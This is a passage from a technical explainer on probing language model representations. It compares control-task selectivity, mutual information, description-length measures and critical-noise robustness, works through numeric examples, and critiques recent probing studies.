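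This is a reasonable warning about accuracy, but it doesn't show that parts of speech are easier to read from layer 2. Selectivity rose only because accuracy on the random tags fell by 6.0 points. A layer that discarded word identity and left the parts of speech as readable as before would also gain selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes only from the probe. It tested a method that uses prompts to extract labels from the model, which reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. Measured by selectivity, this method would rank last among those tested, although another comparison in the same paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own data also conflict with the assumption. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn random tags equally well from any representation, but their linear probe scored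 about 76% on random tags from an untrained network and 65% from ELMo's layer 2.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. People have to memorise words to know a language, so a good account of linguistic knowledge may need some memorisation. They also point out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. The task is therefore very unlike real tagging, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

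Selectivity is most useful for checking whether a probe is too powerful. Ranking representations requires measuring how hard the real property is to learn from each one.

### Why mutual information doesn't help

Mutual information is an obvious candidate. It measures how much knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T. The formula is I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. On average, a probe's log loss on new data can't be lower than H(T|R), so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of H(T|R). Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however large.

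But they also prove that the exact mutual information can't tell representations apart:

1. A model computes its vectors from the sentence alone. Processing can't create information, so the vectors contain no more information about the property than the sentence does.
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so it is possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from them.
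3. Since that reconstruction can't create information either, the sentence contains no more information about the property than the vectors do.
4. The two amounts must be equal.

The same argument applies to an untrained network if it also gives different sentences different vectors. Applying an invertible transformation to the vectors also leaves mutual information unchanged. Mutual information would therefore be the same for a trained model, a random one and the original text, so it distinguishes them even less well than accuracy does.

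Suppose one representation consists of two random bits, a and b, and the property is whether they differ. A second representation consists of a and a bit that is 1 when a and b differ. Each representation can be computed from the other, and each contains exactly one bit of information about the property. A linear probe can read the property perfectly from the second representation, but its accuracy on the first can't exceed 75%.

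Estimates of mutual information vary because real probes are imperfect and data are limited. Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT, an early Transformer, with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so BERT provided an extra 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty.

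In six of the eleven languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText. According to the theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, because a fastText vector depends only on the word, and BERT's vectors also identify the word. The negative results must therefore come from estimation error. Even for grammatical dependencies, BERT's largest advantage was about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should define and measure how easy the information is to extract.

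Their theorem also affects how to probe failed recall items. The activations for the whole prompt nearly always contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, including the value the model failed to return, so we should expect a powerful enough probe to find that value somewhere in them. A useful test has to specify which activations the probe reads, such as those at the last token, and how much training it gets.

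### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how easily a property can be extracted by counting the bits needed to send its labels to someone who already has the representations. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the receiver can soon predict most of them, and the rest of the message is short.

The number of bits needed to send a label depends on how well the receiver can predict it. If the sender and receiver use the same probe, and the probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits. This is the log loss from the previous section, measured in bits. A label with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 66% takes 0.6 bits and one with 96.6% takes 0.05 bits.

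But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, and sending its millions of weights would take far more bits than sending the labels. The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seed and training method, and the sender then transmits the labels in blocks.

1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any prediction. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
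2. Both sides train a probe on the labels sent so far. Because they use the same data and settings, they get the same probe.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. Both sides train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat from step 3 until none are left.

The description length is the total number of bits, L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ). The sum runs over all labels after the first block, xᵢ is the representation of item i, yᵢ is its label, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the blocks before item i's block. In practice, the researcher transmits nothing and only trains the probes and adds up their losses.

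Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each with two possible values, and the blocks end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. The table compares two representations, A and B.

| Labels | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–500 | First 100 labels | 0.05 | 20 | 0.6 | 240 |
| 501–1,000 | First 500 labels | 0.05 | 25 | 0.05 | 25 |
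| All 1,000 | | | 145 | | 365 |

By the last block, both probes predict equally well, so their final accuracy can be the same. The 220-bit difference comes entirely from the middle block, because the probe on A can learn the property from 100 examples and the probe on B needs more. Sending all the labels without predictions would take 1,000 bits, so A compresses them by a factor of 6.9 and B by 2.7.

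Voita and Titov also divide the total into one part for the data and one for learning the probe. The data part is the number of bits needed to send the labels if the receiver had the final probe from the start. If the final probe needs 0.05 bits per label for both A and B, the data part is 50 bits for each. The learning part is 95 bits for A and 315 for B.

They also tested a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It generally gave similar results and removed units the probe didn't need. A probe on layer 0 started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. It had 33 and 49 units left after training on real tags, and 214 and 137 after training on random ones. The online code is easier to add to an existing experiment, because it uses an ordinary probe.

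### What description length adds to accuracy

The control task provides the clearest evidence for description length. The next table shows Voita and Titov's results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, with online description lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, real tags | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
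| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real part-of-speech tags, but it needs 1.7 times as many bits to encode the random ones. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here. In a sense it is right, because layer 0 ignores context, and a word's part of speech can change with context while its random tag never does. But description length also reflects how much the probe has to learn to reach its score, which accuracy doesn't show.

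Selectivity and description length also rank the layers differently. In this table, layer 2 has the higher selectivity (7.9 points against 5.6), while layer 1 has the shorter code for the real tags. Code length more directly measures how easily a probe can learn parts of speech.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%), but layer 2 did with another (97.48% to 97.38%). The two layers' description lengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

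The evidence is weaker for trained and random networks. The table gives Voita and Titov's results for layer 1 and the ratio of the random network's figure to the trained network's.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Ratio of error rates | Kilobits, trained / random | Ratio of description lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 2.0 | 192 / 294 | 1.5 |
| Phrase types | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1.6 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.9 |
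| Grammatical dependencies | 94.0% / 90.3% | 1.6 | 74 / 106 | 1.4 |
| Named entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 1.3 | 27 / 35 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles (who did what) | 91.9% / 84.4% | 1.9 | 212 / 365 | 1.7 |
| Coreference (which words mean the same thing) | 92.9% / 90.7% | 1.3 | 51 / 65 | 1.3 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 1.2 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.3 |

Voita and Titov say that accuracy doesn't adequately reflect such differences. The accuracies look similar partly because many are close to 100%. In five of the seven tasks, the ratio of error rates is at least as large as the ratio of description lengths, so for this comparison, reporting error rates would have helped about as much as switching to description length.

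Description length also depends on the probe. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) notes that the score reflects both the information in the representation and the complexity and inductive biases of the chosen probe. Any measure of ease has this dependence, because a property can be easy for one kind of probe to learn and hard for another.

### When the ranking depends on the amount of data

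In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), Whitney, Song and colleagues object that description length can rank the same representations differently depending on the number of labels. In their part-of-speech experiment with 461 labels, ELMo's layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest code, at 52,649 nats against 92,403 for layer 0. Rankings by validation loss can also change with the number of labels.

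The reversal happens because description length depends mostly on how quickly a probe learns when the dataset is small, and on how well it eventually predicts when the dataset is large. Suppose a third representation, C, needs 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels of the earlier example and 0.15 bits per label after that. With 1,000 labels, its description length is 235 bits, which is shorter than B's. Beyond 2,300 labels, B has the shorter code.

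Whitney and colleagues' solution is to fix how good the predictions have to be, instead of the number of labels. They call the resulting measure surplus description length:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

L(i) is a probe's expected loss on new data after training on i examples, and ε is the loss that counts as success. Only loss above ε adds to the total. If more data never make the probe worse, further examples add nothing to the total once the loss reaches ε.

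The next table gives both measures for the three representations, under the assumptions that the loss is constant within each block and that the last rate still holds at 10,000 labels.

| Representation | Description length, 1,000 labels | Description length, 10,000 labels | Surplus, ε = 0.1 | Surplus, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 595 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 365 | 815 | 290 | 240 |
| C | 235 | 1,585 | No finite value | 80 |

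The surplus doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on the target ε. C can never meet a target of 0.1 bits but ties for first place at 0.2, so the researcher's choice of ε can still change the ranking, though ε is at least an explicit standard. Whitney and colleagues recommend setting ε according to the needs of the application. For research benchmarks, they suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε, which ensures that the target is achievable.

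Surplus description length also shows when there is too little data to decide. With 461 labels and a target of ε = 0.1, Whitney and colleagues could report only a lower bound for each ELMo layer, because no probe had reached the target. With 474,838 labels, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Layer 0 hadn't reached the target, so its surplus was a censored value, known only to be above 40,883 nats.

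*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) addresses the opposite difficulty, when a researcher has limited data and doesn't know the best possible loss. It replaces that loss with the trained predictor's test loss. With 1,000 labels, if the test loss equals the number of bits used per label in the last block, the excess is 95 bits for A, 315 for B and 85 for C.

C now ranks first, even though its predictions are worse than A's. A probe that learned nothing would rank even higher, with an excess of 0, because its total description length and its test loss would both be 1 bit per label. A report of excess description length therefore needs to include the test loss.

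### Results from current language models

Control tasks are still common, and newer models show the same gap between accuracy and selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in six languages. One probe identified a word's lexeme, its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Another identified its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

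In the early layers, a linear probe identified the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but its selectivity was close to zero. For inflection in English, accuracy stayed around 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, and selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani conclude that the high lexeme accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations.

However, the low selectivity for lexemes may partly result from the test itself. The control task gives each word form a random label, and a word form usually determines its lexeme too. Both tasks therefore largely require the probe to recognise the word and remember its label. Inflection is different because thousands of words share the past tense, so a probe can learn a general rule. The lexeme result is a reason to distrust the accuracy figures, but it doesn't show that the early layers fail to represent which word they received.

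A control task should preserve any shortcut that a probe could use on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an intervention that transplants a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B, and all 50 had positive selectivity.

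Shuffling all the labels is a much weaker check. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to classify the evidence a model had received into three states. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy was 0.91 with real labels and 0.330 with shuffled ones, close to the one-in-three chance level. But when each example gets an independent random label, even a probe that memorises its whole training set can't predict the labels of new examples. The result helps rule out errors in the test procedure, but it is little evidence of whether the probe memorised words or phrases that recur in the test set.

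Probes on untrained networks don't always do well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe to separate true statements from false ones using layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. Judging whether a statement is true takes knowledge that random weights don't contain, so this is convincing evidence that training made the difference. But 1.0 is the highest possible AUROC, so it can't distinguish between trained models that all reach it, even if truth is easier to read from some than from others.

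In other cases, chance is too low a baseline. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used a probe to locate a disturbance injected into a model's activations. Accuracy reached 53.0% close to the injection, but at most 14.8% farther away. The 14.8% was above chance but no evidence of success, because the probe scored 14.1% at that distance with no injection. For the two strongest injections, the trained model's scores at that distance were below those of a random network.

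*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained model with many copies that have random weights, because a single random network does not show how much probe scores vary by chance. In one of the paper's experiments, probes were trained on BERT and on 100 such copies.

### What to fix and report

A description length means little without the settings that produced it. The table lists what an evaluator should hold constant when comparing models.

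| Choice | What to fix and report |
|---|---|
| Probe family | The architecture and number of weights, with results for a linear probe and for one with a hidden layer |
| Data | The same labelled items in the same order, the number of labels, the block boundaries and the loss after each block |
| Regularisation | Weight decay, dropout and the stopping rule, with the same method for choosing them |
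| Scaling | How the vectors were centred and rescaled before training |
| Seeds | The spread of results over several seeds and several orders of the data |
| Baselines | The majority class, a control task, untrained networks and the text without the model |

Reporting the loss after each block lets readers calculate the surplus for any target within the measured range. A few unusual examples in a small early block can noticeably change the total, so it is important to repeat the experiment with the data in several different orders.

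The majority baseline matters when some labels are more common than others. If 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are "yes", always answering "yes" is 90% accurate. A code based only on these proportions needs 469 bits instead of 1,000, so it compresses the labels by a factor of 2.1 without using the representations. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression relative to a code that treats all labels as equally likely, which makes datasets of different sizes comparable. For unbalanced labels, the evaluator should also report compression relative to the code based on the label proportions.

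*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) handles class imbalance with balanced accuracy, the average recall across the two classes, so always answering "yes" would score 50%. The paper also trains a probe on short strings of characters from the text, without the model's activations. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the representations, the wording alone may explain the result.

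The number of control runs limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared real word categories with 20 random versions at each of 32 training stages of Pythia-160M, a small language model. If the real result beats all 20, the p-value is still 1/21, or about 0.048. With 99 random versions, it could be as low as 0.01.

Comparing models with vectors of different sizes requires extra care because a linear probe has four times as many weights for a 4,096-dimensional vector as for a 1,024-dimensional one. An evaluator can project both onto the same number of random directions, but this may discard more from one model than from the other, so the evaluator should also report results for the full vectors.

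Whitney and colleagues normalized their image representations to zero mean and unit variance before probing, so that differences in scale wouldn't affect how fast the probes learned. This is sensible for measuring ease of learning, but it removes scale information that a measure of critical noise may need.

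## Measuring how much noise a representation withstands

Description length compares representations by how much data a probe needs to learn a property from them. Another approach adds random noise to the vectors, without retraining the probe, until the probe fails. Probes that all score 100% on clean vectors may fail at very different noise levels, so this measure can still vary when accuracy has reached its ceiling. But the result also depends on the size of a model's activations, and this explains most of the initial apparent findings in the main study of the method.

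### The procedure

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applies the method to a property with two equally common values.

1. Train a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations at one layer.
2. Save the activations for the test items and measure the probe's accuracy on them.
3. Add independent random noise to every coordinate of the saved vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Don't retrain the probe.
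4. Measure the accuracy again and repeat with larger values of σ. The original grid was 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and an extended grid adds 30 and 100.
5. Record the smallest σ on the grid at which accuracy falls below 0.6, which is 10 points above chance. This is the layer's critical noise. If accuracy never falls that far, record the largest σ on the grid.

A representation is fragile if its critical noise is low. The test adds noise to saved vectors rather than to the running model, so it takes little compute. Reblitz-Richardson ran all the experiments in about six hours on a laptop.

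### A formula for linear probes

For a linear probe, a short formula gives the expected accuracy without random draws. As before, the probe computes w·h + b for a vector h, and m is the item's margin, its signed distance from the boundary.

1. Noise ε changes the probe's output by w·ε.
2. The coordinates of ε are independent and each has standard deviation σ, so w·ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖w‖.
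3. Dividing by ‖w‖ turns this into a distance. The noise moves the point towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the vector has.
4. The prediction is right unless the point moves more than m in the wrong direction, so it is right with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The expected accuracy on a test is the average of Φ(m/σ) over its items, and the critical noise σ* is the σ at which this average equals the threshold τ. If every item has the same margin m, then σ* = m/Φ⁻¹(τ), which is m/0.253 for τ = 0.6.

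Suppose every item has a margin of 0.5 in one representation and 2 in another.

| Noise σ | Accuracy, margin 0.5 | Accuracy, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| Critical noise | 2.0 | 7.9 |

Clean accuracy can't distinguish the two representations, but their critical noise differs by a factor of four.

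Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause an error, uses the same relationship in reverse to infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the example of a linear model that makes errors 1% of the time when σ is 0.1, so its boundary must be about 0.23 away. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derives a guarantee that also covers nonlinear classifiers. If a two-class classifier gives an answer with probability p under noise σ, that answer remains the most common one under noise after any shift of the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

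The formula also shows that a linear probe's critical noise depends only on its margins. Reblitz-Richardson describes the measure as sensitive to both margin and redundancy (several directions encoding the same property), but redundancy raises a linear probe's critical noise only by increasing the margin. If k coordinates each equal +a for one class and −a for the other, and the probe weights them equally, the margin is a√k, so four coordinates give twice the critical noise of one.

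When margins vary between items, the accuracy threshold determines which items affect critical noise most. Suppose one representation has a margin of 1.25 on every item, while another has a margin of 0.5 on half the items and 2 on the rest. At a threshold of 0.6, their critical noise is nearly the same, 4.93 and 4.88, because at such high noise levels accuracy depends mostly on the average margin. At a threshold of 0.95, the values are 0.76 and 0.39, because the items with small margins fail first. The higher threshold is therefore better for finding when errors will begin.

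### Why large activations look robust

Doubling every activation doubles the critical noise. If h becomes 2h, a probe with half the original weights and the same offset gives exactly the same outputs, but every item is now twice as far from the boundary. A margin of 0.5 becomes 1, and the critical noise rises from 2.0 to 3.9. (A probe that trains for a fixed number of steps may not find exactly this solution, so the measured value may not quite double.)

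In a network with ReLU units, doubling a layer's incoming weights and biases while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output the same, as in the examples from Braun and colleagues. However, it doubles the critical noise at that layer.

Researchers usually measure the size of activations by their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared value. In OLMo-2 1B, a small language model from the research institute Ai2, the RMS grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 0.3 is therefore more than twice the size of a typical early activation but less than a third of a typical late one. If an early layer and a late layer encoded a property equally well, the early one would still look more fragile.

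The usual correction is to divide each layer's activations by their RMS, retrain the probe and add noise to the rescaled vectors, so that doubling the activations doesn't change the measured noise tolerance.

Reblitz-Richardson argues that raw critical noise is still a useful measure of practical sensitivity to disturbances. This is reasonable if the size of the disturbance doesn't depend on the activations. But rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic grow with the size of the numbers, so the normalised value is more relevant there.

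### Noise tolerance during pre-training

Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise in 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps from the start of training to step 36,000. At each of the model's 16 layers, a probe learned to separate moral from neutral sentences in 240 pairs that differ by one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Each probe's input was the average of all the token vectors in a sentence.

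The table gives averages over layers, with the noise results also averaged over ten random draws.

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

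Accuracy stays near 0.95 from step 4,000 onwards, while critical noise falls from 18.3 to 4.7. At face value, the moral distinction becomes about four times easier to disrupt.

When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement with normalised activations, most of the change disappeared. The average rose from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. The raw and normalised figures are consistent only if typical activations shrank roughly fourfold over this period. The noise tolerance of the model's moral representations may therefore hardly have changed.

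These normalised values are high, with noise in each coordinate about 14 times larger than a typical activation, because only the part of the noise along the probe's weight vector can change the probe's output. By the formula, a critical noise of 13.8 corresponds to an average margin of about 3.5, which is small compared with the length of a vector with 2,048 coordinates and an RMS of 1, about 45.

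Normalisation also reduced the difference between layers. In raw units, the late layers tolerated 14.7 times as much noise as the early layers at step 10,000 and 7.1 times as much at step 36,000. After normalisation, the ratio was between 1.8 and 3.1, and in 8 of the 37 checkpoints tolerance no longer increased from early to middle to late layers.

A harder version of the task gave the same result. A classifier that sees only which words occur can get 86% on the original pairs, so a probe that succeeds there may be doing little more than separating morally loaded words from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 pairs whose moral status depends on context, such as lying to parents to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. The word-only classifier reached 63% on these. At the end of OLMo-2 1B's training, a probe trained on three types of pair classified a fourth type with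 84.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the word-only classifier. This is good evidence that the representations contain more than which words occur.

Noise tolerance for the harder pairs also seemed to decline after accuracy levelled off near 77%. Reblitz-Richardson had decided in advance to count the decline as real if critical noise fell by at least 1.0 between steps 7,000 and 30,000 and by more than the spread across four random splits of the data. It fell from 4.65 to 2.46, and the largest spread was 0.84, so the decline met both conditions. In a later run, raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8 after accuracy levelled off, but the normalised value rose from 4.1 to 5.9. Repeating the experiment with new data splits couldn't have exposed the error, because activation size affected every split in the same way.

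The evidence from a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, is less complete. Across five checkpoints, its raw critical noise rose from 2.9 to 6.2, the opposite of the later trend in the smaller model. Reblitz-Richardson didn't report normalised values for it, and at the last checkpoint the late layers averaged 10.0, the highest value on the grid.

A follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), describes the earlier work as showing that moral encoding becomes more robust throughout training. The figures for OLMo-2 1B don't support this, since the raw values fall after step 10,000 and the normalised ones are nearly flat.

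### Three training corpora with tied accuracy

One result still holds after correcting for scale. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, each on a different text: a collection of fairy tales and fables, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. All three runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

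| Training text | Best layer's probe accuracy | Layers with critical noise below 10 | Mean critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.740 | 6 of 16 | 7.38 |
| Moral statements | 0.750 | 10 of 16 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 0.750 | 7 of 16 | 6.94 |

The model trained on moral statements looks the most fragile, although its probe is as accurate as the others. This shows that critical noise can separate representations with tied accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that the measure works when accuracy is saturated, because accuracy here is below its ceiling: the same kind of probe averages about 0.95 later in pre-training.

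The tie is also uncertain. The test set has 96 sentences, so 0.740 and 0.750 correspond to 71 and 72 correct answers. An accuracy of 0.75 on 96 sentences has a standard error of 4.4 points, so real differences of several points could have gone unnoticed.

The mean critical noise gives no information beyond the layer counts. Each mean equals the average you get when every fragile layer has a value of 3 and every other layer has a value of 10. For the moral statements, that average is (10 × 3 + 6 × 10)/16 = 5.63. The models therefore differ only in how many layers crossed the threshold at σ = 3, and some layers may have crossed it only narrowly.

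In an addendum, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment and calculated critical noise from the probes' margins instead of the grid. The activations of the model trained on moral statements were about 10% smaller than those of the other two, so part of the original difference came from activation scale.

| Measure, averaged over layers | Moral statements | The two other models |
|---|---|---|
| RMS of the activations | 2.21 | 2.42 and 2.45 |
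| Critical noise, raw | 2.90 | 4.11 and 4.63 |
| Critical noise, normalised | 1.37 | 1.75 and 1.87 |

The model trained on moral statements is still the most fragile after normalisation. Reblitz-Richardson estimates its normalised difference from the story model at 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so the difference could be large or almost zero.

Scale explains only about a quarter of the relative difference in critical noise between the model trained on moral statements and the others. That model's critical noise is 29% to 37% lower than the others' in raw units and 22% to 27% lower after normalisation. Reblitz-Richardson says that normalisation removes about two-thirds of the gap, because the difference from the story model falls from 1.34 to 0.44. But these two numbers have different units, and dividing by an RMS above 2 would shrink any absolute difference.

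A greater weakness is that the comparison uses only one fine-tuned model per text, so it can't show how much critical noise varies between training runs on the same text. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found that LoRA fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in a model's activations whatever the training data contain. Several runs on each text would show whether critical noise differs more between texts than between runs.

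The cause of the fragility is also unclear. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the repeated sentence patterns and so formed features with small margins. Consistent with this, training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on the moral statements but only from 4.3 to 4.0 on the stories. But the two texts also differed in length. At 1,000 steps of two 1,024-token sequences, the model would have gone through the stories about eight times and the moral statements about four times. Training on equally repetitive statements with no moral content would help separate the effect of repetition from the effect of moral content.

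Raw critical noise is safe to compare only when the vectors come from the same layer of the same model, for example when comparing how robustly that layer encodes two properties. Reblitz-Richardson recommends normalised critical noise for comparing layers and raw critical noise for comparisons within a layer, which isn't strict enough. The fine-tuned models differed in scale even at matching layers, and the decline during pre-training, which also came from comparing the same layers at different times, mostly disappeared after normalisation.

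### Problems with the noise grid

A coarse grid rounds critical noise up to the next value tested. On the original grid, true values of 1.1 and 2.9 both become 3, while 3.1 becomes 10. The original grid also censors values above 10, recording them as 10. It therefore gives the same result for a margin of 2.6, where critical noise is slightly above 10, and a margin of 26, where it is above 100.

These errors can noticeably distort an average over layers. The late-layer average of 44.0 at step 10,000 could come from four layers with a value of 30 and one with a value of 100. If that one layer had crossed the threshold at 30 instead, the average over all 16 layers would have been 14.1 rather than 18.4. Averaging the logarithms of the values would reduce the effect of any single layer.

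Censoring can reverse a comparison. In the fine-tuning experiment, normalising the grid values made the model trained on moral statements look more robust than the others, the opposite of the result from the margins. This could happen if a layer reaches the limit of 10 in two models with an activation RMS of 2.21 and 2.45. Dividing by the RMS gives 4.5 and 4.1, so the model with smaller activations appears to tolerate more noise, although the true critical noise of both is unknown.

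For a linear probe, the evaluator can calculate critical noise from the margins instead of searching a grid of noise levels. The expected accuracy is the average of Φ(m/σ), which approaches 50% as σ grows, so it always crosses 60% at some σ if the clean accuracy is above 60%. A nonlinear probe requires a finer and wider grid, or a smooth curve fitted to accuracy at many noise levels. If the critical noise still lies beyond the grid, the evaluator should report it as censored.

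Calculating from the margins also avoids variation between random draws of noise, which can be large on small tests. In the follow-up study, Reblitz-Richardson trained separate probes for six moral categories, such as care and fairness, and tested each on 16 sentences. With so few sentences, a probe with an expected accuracy of 75% under noise would fall below 60% in about 8% of single draws, if its errors are independent. After Reblitz-Richardson averaged over ten draws, the differences between categories were no longer reliable, but a standard model still tolerated about 2.3 times as much noise as a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this gap to activation scale too.

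### Floor effects

Critical noise also has a floor. If a probe's clean accuracy is below 0.6, the procedure records the smallest σ on the grid, even though noise didn't cause the failure. Some of the early rise in critical noise during pre-training therefore only reflects layers whose clean accuracy had just passed 0.6.

Differences in clean accuracy above the floor also matter, because a probe that starts at 77% has to lose 17 points to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 96% has to lose 36. An evaluator can reduce this problem by setting each probe's threshold halfway between its clean accuracy and chance, which is 63.5% for the first probe and 73% for the second. The evaluator should leave out probes close to chance, because they have little accuracy to lose.

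Both classes must receive noise. Zolfaghari's initial analysis added noise to the activations of only one class, which a later control corrected. If a linear probe starts at 100% accuracy and only one of two equally common classes gets noise, accuracy on that class approaches 50% while accuracy on the other stays at 100%. Overall accuracy then never falls below 75%, so it would never reach a threshold of 60%.

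### Uneven covariance

Dividing by the RMS equalises the overall size of the activations but not how they spread across directions. Suppose two layers each have two coordinates, and only the second encodes the property. In layer A, both coordinates are either +1 or −1. In layer B, the first is ±1.4 and the second is ±0.2. Both layers have an RMS of 1 and a clean accuracy of 100%, but their margins are 1 and 0.2, so their critical noise levels are 3.9 and 0.8.

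Layer B encodes the property less robustly if the noise is equally strong in every direction. If the noise is weaker in directions where the activations vary less, the difference in robustness may disappear.

One way to check is to whiten the vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening gives both layers a margin of 1. Reblitz-Richardson suggests such a control for the twofold difference between early and late layers that remained after normalisation, but didn't run it.

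One drawback of whitening is that it removes every difference that an invertible linear map could produce, including the kind that made model 2 less resistant to noise than model 1 in the Paris and Rome example. It also needs a lot of data. With 2,048 coordinates, the 384 training sentences of the moral task leave most directions with no measured variation, so the evaluator would have to estimate the covariance from a larger set of unlabelled text. Reporting results with and without whitening would show whether a conclusion depends on it.

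### Scoring the model's output instead of a probe

Other researchers add noise inside the model as it runs and observe its final answers. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) adds noise to one layer at a time to find which parts of a network would tolerate imprecise hardware.

The counterpart to critical noise is the midpoint noise level, which *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes as the σ at which accuracy is halfway between its clean value and the level expected from guessing. Borras and colleagues estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy at many noise levels, which reduces the rounding problem and gives an error estimate. The fit can fail because accuracy in some networks fell, levelled off, and then fell again. Such a curve has two midpoints, so a single number would describe it badly.

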